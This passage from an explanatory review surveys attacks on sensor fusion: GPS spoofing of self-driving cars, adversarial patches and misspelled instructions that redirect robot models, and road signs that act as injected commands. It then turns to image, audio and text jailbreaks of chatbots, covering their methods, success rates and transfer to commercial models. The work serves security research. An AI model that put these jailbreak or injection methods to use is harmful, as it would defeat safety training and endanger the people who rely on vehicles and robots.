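Each reading moves the estimate more when the estimate is less certain. The filter also tests for outliers to guard against bad readings. The version in Baidu Apollo, which Shen and colleagues studied, treats a reading as an outlier if (z − x)²/(P + R) is above 3.841, meaning the reading is more than about two standard deviations from its expected value.

This test protects the filter well when the estimate's uncertainty is low. Suppose the estimate and the satellite reading each have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A false reading can then be off by about 14 centimetres before the filter flags it, and it moves the estimate by at most 7 centimetres. If the estimate's standard deviation rises to 20 centimetres, the filter will accept a reading that is off by 40 centimetres, and that reading moves the estimate by 38 centimetres.

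Once false readings have moved the position estimate far enough, correct lidar readings start to look like outliers. The outlier test still works as designed, but it compares each reading with an estimate that is already wrong. The filter then stops using the lidar readings, and the attacker effectively controls the estimated position. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false satellite positions in every ten-second stretch of a four-minute Apollo recording. In 76% of these stretches, even the worst attack couldn't shift the position estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to push a car off a local road. In 14%, it could shift the estimate by more than 2 metres. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, no attack shifted the estimate by more than 8 centimetres, so the danger arises when ordinary noise makes the filter uncertain.

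An attacker can't see how certain the filter is, but can follow the car and watch how it responds. The attack applies a small false offset until the car drifts noticeably, then increases the offset. With the best settings for each of six recorded drives, the attack would have pushed the car off the road within two minutes at least 97% of the time on every drive. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rate was 84.2%. Random false positions succeeded only 3.7% of the time on the Apollo recording.

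Fusion turned a simple attack into one that requires tailgating, precise tracking and patience, but fusion failed to protect the car when the filter's confidence was low. These results come from recorded drives, not attacks on cars on the road. They also assume that the car steers by its estimated position and has no separate check that it is in its lane.

Some filters give much less protection. Shen and colleagues ran the same Apollo recording through an open-source filter designed for drones, and attacks using random false positions succeeded 95.9% of the time. That filter's normal error on the recording was 1.17 metres, already more than the shift the attacker needed. The reported error for Apollo's filter is about 5 centimetres. The test used data from a car, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed on a drone in flight.

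### Training against attacks on one sensor

Adversarial training greatly improved some models that combine images, sound and text, but it has worked less well for fused car sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained versions of one object detector on camera images, lidar data or both, all recorded by Waymo cars.

Before adversarial training, fusing the camera and lidar helped. On clean data, mean average precision was 0.361 with early fusion and 0.350 with late fusion, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the lidar alone. When Wang and colleagues attacked one sensor, the fused models also did better than a model that used only that sensor.

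Training the fused models against camera attacks made them much easier to fool through the lidar, and early fusion's score on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. Training against lidar attacks usually made the models easier to fool through the camera, though the effect was smaller.

Kim and Ghosh's linear model suggests that training a model against camera attacks may make lidar attacks more damaging, because the trained model may rely more on the lidar for information that both sensors provide.

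This can't be the whole explanation, because training against attacks on one sensor often failed to protect even that sensor. With early fusion, training on camera attacks made the model less robust to most camera attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training made the models' predictions too conservative. One model drew a box that was sure to contain the car but was too large to show where its edges were.

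Attacking both sensors together during training avoided much of the harm and made early fusion somewhat more robust than before when the attacker could alter a whole image or lidar scan. But the gains were small, and late fusion still did worse against camera attacks than it had without adversarial training. Limiting the training attacks to the areas around cars gave better results, often even against attacks on the whole input.

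These results may understate what joint training can do, because Wang and colleagues saved time by training against a fast one-step attack but tested against a stronger one with many steps. They also tested on only 202 Waymo frames. The cross-sensor effect is still a good reason to test every sensor after training against attacks on one of them.

### Checking sensors against one another

A car can also look for disagreements between its sensors. If the satellite receiver reports movement while the camera shows a stationary street, something is wrong. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a model that does this by comparing satellite data with camera frames, speed and other motion data. It caught every case in which the satellite data falsely showed a stationary car moving. It also caught 53 to 56 of 60 cases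 of another type of attack, which it could detect by recognising that the car was moving.

These checks work best when the attacker can't alter the data that would expose the attack. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that the checks can catch false satellite signals if the lidar and radar are intact, but may miss an attacker who manipulates those sensors too. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that an attacker who knows how the measurements relate can often make the false ones consistent. This is why fake lidar points in line with a real car pass a camera check, even though the attacker hasn't touched the camera.

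The alarm threshold is another difficulty. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets its threshold at the largest disagreement between the GPS and the car's own sensors during normal driving. This avoids false alarms on the drives used to set the threshold, but it lets through any attack that stays below it. Shen and colleagues' attack starts with small offsets, so it may not trigger such an alarm until the car has begun to drift.

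A stricter threshold can produce too many alarms. Apollo's filter receives about 18,000 lidar positions an hour. If the errors follow the normal distribution the filter assumes, its outlier test will flag 5% of the positions even without an attack, or about 900 an hour. The filter can safely ignore a few readings, but the car can't brake every time one is flagged. Waiting for three outliers in a row would cut the false alarms to about two an hour if the errors were independent. But real errors often last for several readings, and waiting gives an attacker more time.

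Checks can also create new ways to attack. Hallyburton and colleagues examined a defence called CARLO, which rejects an object as fake if many lidar pulses appear to have passed through it. An attacker can put fake points behind a real car, so that the pulses seem to have gone through the car and CARLO rejects it. In simulation this worked up to about 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away. As in the earlier example of combining yes-or-no answers, a rule that guards against fake obstacles can make real ones easier to hide.

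Even a correct alarm may not show which sensor is wrong, and the car must then either stop or continue on unreliable data. Zhou and colleagues recommend designing systems that estimate each sensor's reliability and can keep working safely when one is badly degraded.

### From a missed object to a crash

A detector's mistake doesn't always change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and others in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system. Such a system tracks objects over time and plans the car's movements, so a few correct frames may be enough to keep the car safe.

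The later stages can also make an attack easier. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of a fake car meant to force a sudden stop. It is difficult to create one right in front of a modern lidar, but more practical to create one farther away and move it towards the victim. The driving system may then predict a collision and brake hard, even though the fake car never comes close.

Tests that leave out a car's safety features may overstate the danger of attacks. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) criticises most earlier studies for ignoring these features. It tests several of them together, but only in simulation, so their effect in real cars remains uncertain. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simulator to test attacks meant to make a car stop or steer off course, against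 three complete driving programs. It notes that researchers still don't know which parts of these programs do most to keep a car safe under attack.

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found limited real-world testing. Only a few of the studies examined sensor fusion. The paper argues that attackers now exploit the redundancy that should make these cars safer. That fairly describes the take-over effect, where the filter's outlier test excludes the correct sensor. It fits the altered traffic cone less well, because the second sensor made that attack harder, though not hard enough to prevent it.

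*SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested an attack on real ground vehicles. The researchers aimed lasers at the lidar and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three lidar-based positioning programs. An attacker can therefore also mislead the lidar that corrects a false satellite position. A car that compared its lidar and satellite positions might notice an error that large, unless the attacker made the satellite position wrong by the same amount.

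## How exposed are robots controlled by vision-language-action models?

Most of the driving systems described so far detect objects before planning movements, so later stages can sometimes compensate for a detector's mistake. A vision-language-action model is instead a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", directly into a robot's movements. Some of these models also use proprioception, the robot's own measurements of its joint or hand positions, and a few use touch.

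### From pictures and words to movements

OpenVLA, an open model that many researchers have attacked, outputs seven numbers at each step: three to move the robot's hand, three to rotate it, and one to open or close the gripper. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and chooses one, much as a language model chooses its next word. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attacker has to shift the choice by many bins to have much effect.

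Other models plan several movements at once, carry out the first few and then take new pictures. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them in simulation, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T from Nvidia. At 20 movements a second, π0.5 took new pictures after every five and GR00T after every eight. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 receives position readings as text in its prompt, while an earlier version of GR00T feeds them directly to the part that generates movements.

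Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so early mistakes can lead to larger ones. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive a limit on this growth. Let δₖ be the distance between the robot's actual and intended states after k decisions, and let εₖ be the error in its next movement. Then

δₖ₊₁ ≤ αδₖ + Lεₖ,

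where L measures how strongly a movement affects the state and α measures how much an existing deviation can grow before the next decision. Suppose L is 1 and every movement is off by 1 millimetre. After 30 decisions, the total deviation is at most about 10 millimetres if α is 0.9, but it can reach 164 millimetres if α is 1.1. In the second case, the first error alone can contribute 16 millimetres.

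An experiment in *Let It Be Simple* (2026) shows that testing one step at a time can be misleading. Without position readings, a model matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as before, but its success rate on long tasks fell from 85.2% to 2.0%. The demonstration test used recorded pictures, while the pictures in the long tasks depended on the model's own earlier movements. Earlier studies reviewed in *STRONG-VLA* (2026) also found that early errors accumulate, especially on long tasks.

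### Printed patches

Wang, Han and colleagues designed small coloured patches to make OpenVLA fail. They tested the patches on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and placed them where they didn't cover the robot or any objects. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. The most effective patches made it fail every time, so nearly all of the increase came from their design. Some patches designed on a different version of OpenVLA, trained on recordings of real robots, worked just as well.

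On a real arm with one fixed camera, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. This is much lower than in simulation, but Wang, Han and colleagues had not adapted the patch to that robot.

Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) offer an explanation in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They found that some patches produce visual features like those of a second robot, while others suppress the features of the real one. Simply adding a second robot arm to the picture cut OpenVLA's success rate to 7% or less, from between 53% and 78% depending on the type of task.

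In tests on OpenVLA, all seven kinds of adversarial patch reduced the model's success rate to 10% or less. The newer π0 model was more resistant. One patch cut its success rate from 85–95% to 8–40%, but two others had almost no effect on some types of task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards a movement chosen by the attacker, including a version designed only by observing the model's outputs, without access to its parameters.

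### Small changes to the instruction

Attackers can also alter the written instruction. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, Jones and colleagues had earlier added text to an instruction to make OpenVLA produce a chosen movement and keep producing it as the camera image changed. Puthumanaillam and colleagues had the harder goal of making the robot complete a different task. The altered instruction had to stay readable, differ only slightly from the original and not mention the attacker's goal. In one case, a misspelling in "put the bowl on the stove" made the robot put the bowl on a plate.

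In simulation, attacks on nine models had success rates from 82.8% to 97.5%, and the typical attack changed only three or four characters of the instruction. These figures cover only episodes in which the model could do both the original task and the attacker's when told to directly. The attacker could try many instructions on the same model in the same scene, which may be impossible with a robot in use. On a real six-joint arm, similar changes also caused the original task to fail.

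Ordinary rewording does much less damage. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested seven kinds of change to a robot's inputs and surroundings, and changes to the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop in success, 25.3 percentage points. The paper suggests that models often work out the task from the picture rather than from the instruction. They can't do this in one group of LIBERO tasks, which all start from the same scene. When *Let It Be Simple* removed the instruction from those tasks, its model succeeded only 8.8% of the time. A model that infers the task from the scene may be harder to redirect with words, but it may also ignore a legitimate new instruction.

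Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tried cleaning up instructions before they reached π0.5. Correcting the spelling cut the attack success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a fixed list of tasks cut it to 7.4%, while the robot kept 94.2% of its normal performance. The fixed list takes away most of the attacker's freedom, but it also limits users to the tasks on it.

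### Signs that work as commands

A robot that understands language can also receive instructions through its camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put readable signs in front of systems that use a general vision-language model to choose a vehicle's next action. These systems issue decisions such as "stop" or "proceed" and leave the detailed movements to other software, so they aren't strictly vision-language-action models. The table shows how often each system made the decision the attacker wanted, on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

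| Task | GPT-4o, no sign → sign | InternVL, no sign → sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding a particular police car from a drone | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Driving on recorded streets | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Driving a small real vehicle, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Driving a small real vehicle, sign beside its path | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

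The words on the sign mattered more than its appearance. The attack on GPT-4o succeeded only 6.3% of the time in the landing task, and never in the police car task, when the sign had carefully chosen colours but poorly chosen words. In one test with the real vehicle, GPT-4o identified a risk of collision in its written reasoning but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

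In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested a simpler attack on a simulated household robot. They placed stickers in the scene with the name of the object the robot was looking for, and the robot went for the wrong object in 67.8% of 59 episodes. The robot stored the false label in its map, so the mistake persisted after the sticker was out of view.

The robot's original object detector wasn't sensitive to written words. For the experiment, Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and let it override the detector's labels. The ability to connect pictures with language gave an attacker a new way to use the same camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, similarly argues that each new capability brings new vulnerabilities.

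### When a camera fails

Removing or corrupting one input shows whether the others can compensate. Suh and colleagues used a robot with one camera viewing the whole scene and another on its wrist, and made one of the two go black or freeze on an old picture. They also trained each model with and without position readings. The table gives success rates in simulation when the fault began at the start of the task.

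| Camera fault | π0.5 with position readings | π0.5 without | GR00T with position readings | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 12.7% | 44.7% | 32.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These tests used camera faults rather than attacks, but an attacker who controlled a camera's data could do at least as much damage. Position readings helped noticeably when a camera's image went black but hardly at all when it froze. When the wrist camera's image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with position readings and 28.7% without them. On a real robot whose scene camera showed only black, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials with position readings and in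 none without them.

A frozen picture did more damage than a black one because it gave the model false information. When the wrist camera's picture froze, the robot's commands stayed almost normal for the first second, but within two and a half seconds they bore almost no relation to normal commands. *BAT-WAM* (2026) found a similar difference in a model for robot hands. Removing the camera images raised the model's prediction error by 10%, while replacing them with images from other scenes raised it by 193%.

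Adding a camera can make a robot less dependent on its existing one, but it can also create a new weak point. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), changing the scene camera's viewpoint cut the success rate by 67.2 percentage points for a model with only that camera and by 19.0 points for a similar model that also had a wrist camera. But blacking out the wrist camera reduced the second model's success rate to 0.2%.

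Some of this dependence comes from training. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the scene camera blacked out in a fifth of the training examples. Its success rate with a black scene camera rose from about 22% to 94.7%, so the remaining inputs contained nearly all the information it needed. The same training raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53.0%. Similar training for the wrist camera raised success with that camera frozen from zero to only 30.0%, and in some conditions it made the robot touch other objects more often.

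### Position readings and touch as targets

False position readings can cause errors in models that rely on them. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) added errors of up to 5 centimetres and 8 degrees to these readings. NORA and MolmoAct were unaffected because they don't use the readings, and the movements of several other models changed only slightly. Only X-VLA's performance dropped substantially, by about 20 percentage points. X-VLA specifies where the robot's hand should end up, so it depends on accurate readings of where the hand is.

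Those errors were random, and researchers have done little work on deliberate attacks on position readings. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 58 attacks, only four of which directly target a robot's position readings or its stored information about its surroundings. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an attack that alters the training data so that a particular starting joint position later triggers a movement the attacker chose. Defences for one input may not protect the others. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that models trained to withstand visual disturbances were no more robust to other kinds of disturbance.

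Touch input can help robots with tasks such as plugging in a USB connector. The model *τ* (2026) had a 71.25% success rate across four such tasks, compared with 28.75% for π0.5, which lacks touch input. But in *AT-VLA* (2026), feeding touch data to a model throughout the task lowered its success rate, while a gate that controlled when the model used the data raised it.

*TacInno* (2026) measured how much several models depended on touch by replacing the touch data with a constant "no contact" signal. Its own model's success rate at lifting a can fell from 88% to zero. Another model's rate fell only from 94% to 80%, and its success rate at lifting a bottle rose from 61% to 77%. The two models were about equally good at lifting the can with working sensors, but an attacker who could disable those sensors would impair the first far more.

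Touch sensors are also open to physical attack. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, 2026) used hidden magnetic tags to make magnetic touch sensors report false forces, which could cause a robot to crush or drop an object. On real robots, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, provided the robot's grip was within 8 millimetres of the expected position. The tests targeted grip-force control, so they don't show how a vision-language-action model would respond.

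### Checking the camera against the robot's position

An extra input can also help detect an attack on another input. Wang, Xu and Li use position readings to calculate where the robot should appear in the camera image, then compare this with its location according to the model's visual features. If the two disagree, their system searches for the part of the image causing the mismatch and blocks it from influencing the rest.

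In simulation, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under the patch attacks from 10% or less to between 42% and 75%, depending on the patch and the type of task. On a real arm, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The earlier voting examples needed three sensors to correct an attack, but this defence needs only two sources because it assumes the position readings are genuine.

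Wang, Xu and Li also tested adaptive attacks on OpenVLA, in which the patch had to fool the robot without triggering the check. Patches that avoided detection did little more damage than random noise. These tests used one type of attack and one group of tasks. The check could still miss a patch that misleads the model only about other objects, or a camera attack combined with matching false position readings.

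*CertVLA* (2026) instead aims to prove that a patch can't disrupt the robot. Its guarantee applies to attackers who can replace every pixel in one region of limited size with any pattern. The method hides parts of the image in turn and checks whether the resulting actions agree, so the model must run several times for each decision. The guarantee covers changes to the camera images but not to the instruction or the position readings.

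### Limits outside the model

Another approach is to restrict the robot's movements regardless of the model's output. A safety filter checks each command and changes any that would break a rule. For example, a rule might limit the hand's speed towards a stationary obstacle to twice the remaining distance per second. At 10 centimetres away, the hand could approach at 20 centimetres a second, and at 1 centimetre away, at only 2. If the arm follows the filtered commands exactly, the hand never reaches the obstacle. This is a simple example of a control barrier function, a rule that keeps a system within a safe set of states.

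*VLPSA* (2026) applies such a filter to the robot's whole body and anything it is holding, and covers moving obstacles. The filter works without retraining the model and gives the same protection whether an attacker has altered the image, the instruction or the touch data. But it needs to know accurately where the obstacles are, and if it gets that information from the camera under attack, it may fail along with the model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the model's own attention, which an attack on the model might also disrupt.

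Limits on force, speed and working area depend less on camera input. When the wrist camera froze in Suh and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for at least five steps in 36.0% of episodes. A working force limit below 100 newtons would have prevented this, whatever caused the bad command. A boundary around the working area can keep the arm away from people outside it, as long as the robot's position readings are correct.

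Filters can interfere with the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's correction can push a robot into situations that were rare in its training, where the model may perform poorly. To address this, it trains the model on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths.

Physical limits also don't ensure that the robot does the right task. A robot can put the bowl on the plate instead of the stove, or a household robot can deliver the wrong object, without hitting anything, pressing too hard or leaving its working area. Preventing these failures requires a check on the task, such as asking the user to confirm the object and destination before the robot moves.

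## Do images and audio weaken a language model's safety training?

Chatbot developers rely heavily on safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. They do so because chatbots have fewer safeguards like the force limit on a robot arm, which can restrain the arm whatever its model outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what safety training should make it refuse. People were jailbreaking chatbots with text before chatbots accepted images or audio. Images and audio might make jailbreaking easier because an attacker can adjust them more finely than text, and because safety training may have covered them less well.

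### How an image enters a language model

A language model splits text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network processes. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) describes how open models add images to this process. An encoder such as CLIP turns the picture into features, and a smaller network, the projector, converts them into vectors like the ones for tokens. The language model receives these vectors together with those for the user's words. Audio models can work the same way, with an audio encoder.

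An attacker who works with text has to choose from a fixed list of tokens. The gradient may show that a slightly different vector would make a refusal less likely, but usually no token has that vector, so the attacker must try many substitutions to find ones that help. Pixel values and audio samples, however, can change in tiny steps, so an attacker with full access to the model can use the gradient to adjust an image's pixels directly, as in the panda attack.

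Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, a picture takes up the same space as 32 tokens. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possible pictures with the number of ways to fill 32 places from a list of 10,000 words. It takes about 1.2 million bits to specify one of the pictures and about 425 to specify one of the texts. This comparison exaggerates the attacker's freedom, because many of the pictures differ too little to affect the model.

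### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control an attacker gains by adjusting vectors freely. Fort altered the vectors for the first few tokens of a text until the model continued with a sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence that this could force half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to a, the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controlled:

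t_max = κa.

For Pythia-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, κ was about 128, so controlling a single vector was enough to dictate about 128 tokens of output. This figure halved if the attacker controlled only half the numbers in each vector, and also if the same change had to force different outputs from two texts.

Fort explains the law by counting bits. Each vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes 15.6 bits and specifying 128 takes about 2,000. The attacker therefore needs about 16 bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio was between 15 and 25 for five Pythia models of very different sizes, and between 27 and 49 for three other models.

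Replacing tokens gives an attacker much less control than adjusting vectors. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker needed about eight chosen tokens to force one token of output, whereas one freely adjusted vector could force about 24. The token attack needed only about 8 bits of input per bit of output, compared with 22 for the vector attack, but the vector attack was stronger because a vector in that model has 8,192 bits and a token only 15.6. Fort concludes that splitting text into tokens is a powerful defence, and that multimodal models open a "new, broad attack surface" because images bypass it.

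Fort changed the vectors directly, though, and put no limit on the size of the change. A real image has to pass through an encoder and a projector, which may be unable to produce the vectors an attacker wants. If each of MiniGPT-4's 32 image vectors gave as much control as a vector in Pythia-1.4B, one picture could determine about 4,000 tokens. No later study appears to have tested the law on real images.

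A jailbreak also needs far less control than that, because the attacker only has to get the model to write a harmful answer, not dictate its exact words. About 33 tokens of text could force the smallest Pythia model to output four chosen tokens, and a chatbot's user can type thousands of tokens. By this count, text already has enough bits for a jailbreak, so images may help attackers mainly by making attacks easier to find.

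### Image jailbreaks in 2023

In early experiments, image attacks succeeded far more often than text attacks. Carlini and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce a particular toxic phrase, one to three tokens long, in an otherwise harmless conversation. Their best text attack could change 30 tokens and succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a language model with safety training. Image attacks succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Both LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 use Vicuna as their language model.

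The 8% figure is weak evidence of how many text jailbreaks exist. Carlini and colleagues also tested the text attacks on GPT-2, an older model, using problems they had already solved by brute force. The best attack solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. They predicted that a better search would find text that breaks safety-trained models. Qi and colleagues note that Zou and others published text attacks shortly afterwards that worked on a range of language models.

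Qi and colleagues tuned a single image on a small set of hateful sentences, then gave MiniGPT-4 the image with 40 harmful requests. They read ten answers to each request and counted how often the model complied.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Tuned image, changes up to 16/255 | Tuned image, no limit | Tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a social group | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
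| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence or crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The tuned text took up as much of the model's input as the image and needed about 12 times as much computation. Even with no limit on its wording, it worked less well than the image with no limit on its pixels. Qi and colleagues caution that better methods of searching for adversarial text might narrow the gap.

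MiniGPT-4 contains an unmodified copy of Vicuna, so without an image it behaves exactly as Vicuna does. Any text attack on Vicuna also works on MiniGPT-4, and the attacker can now use images as well. This is fairly direct evidence that adding vision made a safety-trained system easier to jailbreak, at least for someone with full access to it. But its safety training was already weak, since it complied with 20% to 50% of the harmful requests even with an ordinary image.

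How easily an image attack succeeds also depends on the model's design. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, attacks on LLaVA needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.86 to the image, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the other models. Fox and colleagues found that a later version of LLaVA lost more accuracy under image attack than Llama 3.2 Vision, although they tested ordinary questions about pictures, not refusals.

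Later attacks did not need full access to the model. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes a method that tunes images without gradients and often came close to Qi and colleagues' success rates. With changes of up to 16/255, it matched their 80% for violence or crime and reached 50.0% for attacks on a social group. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes images made with access only to the vision encoder. Many models reuse a public encoder, so an attacker may have that access even if the language model is secret.

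### Why tuned images rarely worked on other models

Companies usually keep their best models' parameters secret, so an attacker may tune an image on an open model and hope that it transfers, or also works on the secret one. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were tuned on but had little or no effect on others. An image tuned on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group. By contrast, Zou and others had found text strings that transferred from open models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

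The exceptions were nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. The attacked model scored about 87.5%. Three models that differed from it only in having extra training data rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Tuning an image on eight models closely related to the target worked almost perfectly in most cases, but an attacker is unlikely to have that many close relatives of a secret model.

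Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on the fact that two networks can give the same answers while using different internal vectors. Suppose one network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x, and w is the list of weights that turns this vector into an output. Now rotate all the internal vectors in a random way and rotate the weights to match. The result is a second network that gives the same output for every input, so any attack that changes x works equally well on both.

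By contrast, an attack that changes the internal vector directly transfers poorly to the second network. The most damaging change for the first network points in the direction of w, but the second network's weights point in an unrelated direction. If the vectors have H numbers, the average size of the attack's effect on the second network is only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%. The effect shrinks because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular.

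Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to a language model's internal vectors. Developers train each model's projector separately, so the same picture reaches different language models as very different vectors, while text reaches them in a shared form. In tests on 16 models that accept images, text attacks tuned on two of them succeeded up to 100% of the time on some others but failed on a few.

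Experiments without images support the same account. Freely adjusted vectors that jailbroke one language model mostly failed on independently developed models, but they often worked across 13 versions of a single Llama model. The internal vectors of those versions were nearly parallel.

The explanation is incomplete. Image classifiers also have different internal vectors, yet pixel attacks transfer between them, so the explanation depends on projectors differing more than classifiers do. Gupta and colleagues found that the projectors' outputs were dissimilar, but they didn't test models trained on images and text together from the start. They also cite research suggesting that larger models' internal vectors are becoming more alike, which could make image attacks transfer better.

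### Attacks that transfer better

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found in *FORCE* that tuned images tend to depend on the exact parameters of the model under attack, so even minor parameter differences make them fail. They developed a method to reduce this dependence and report that it makes image attacks more useful for testing commercial models.

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved a larger improvement. They tuned one image on one open model and tested it on five others with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The average success rate rose from 6% to 52%. On three commercial models, with a different set of requests, it rose from 20% to 32%.

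The attack also rewords the request, which accounts for part of the increase. In a separate test on four of the five open models, the rewording alone raised the AdvBench success rate from about 6% to 25%, almost entirely because of one model, LLaVA. Adding the image raised it to 58%. The commercial models were also small (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and Cui and colleagues found that transfer generally got weaker as the target model got larger.

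*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images tuned on open models can also bypass the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model. Schaeffer and colleagues had mostly failed to achieve such transfer despite serious efforts, but they did not claim it was impossible. The later results suggest that the apparent protection was partly due to weak attacks.

### Text, pictures and speech compared

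There is less evidence about audio. Only nine of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate involve it. Carlini and Wagner tuned recordings to make a speech recogniser transcribe sentences they chose, but a jailbreak must also overcome a language model's refusal.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, compared text, images and speech using attacks that don't rely on gradients. They made many random variations of each of 159 harmful requests and submitted them until the model complied or they reached a limit of 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The variations changed the spelling of a typed request, the appearance of a picture of the words, or the sound of a recording. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

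| Model | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no speech input |

Image attacks were the least effective against all three models. Speech attacks were more effective than text attacks against Gemini 1.5 Pro, by about 10 percentage points at the same number of tries, but less effective against GPT-4o. The GPT-4o speech tests used a separate version of the model designed for live conversation. Hughes and colleagues also tried other audio attacks, many of which failed.

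An attacker can choose the easiest modality, so a new one matters if it gets the model to comply with requests that attacks through the existing ones couldn't. Speech must have done this for at least some requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 7,200 tries, text alone got GPT-4o to comply with 87% of the requests, so images and speech could add at most 13 percentage points. The success rates for each modality don't show how much they added.

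These rates also depend on how many times the attacker tries. A single unmodified text request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted an input that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Limiting repeated attempts would therefore weaken this attack in any modality, but an image tuned for a particular model may need only one attempt.

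### Geometry or gaps in training?

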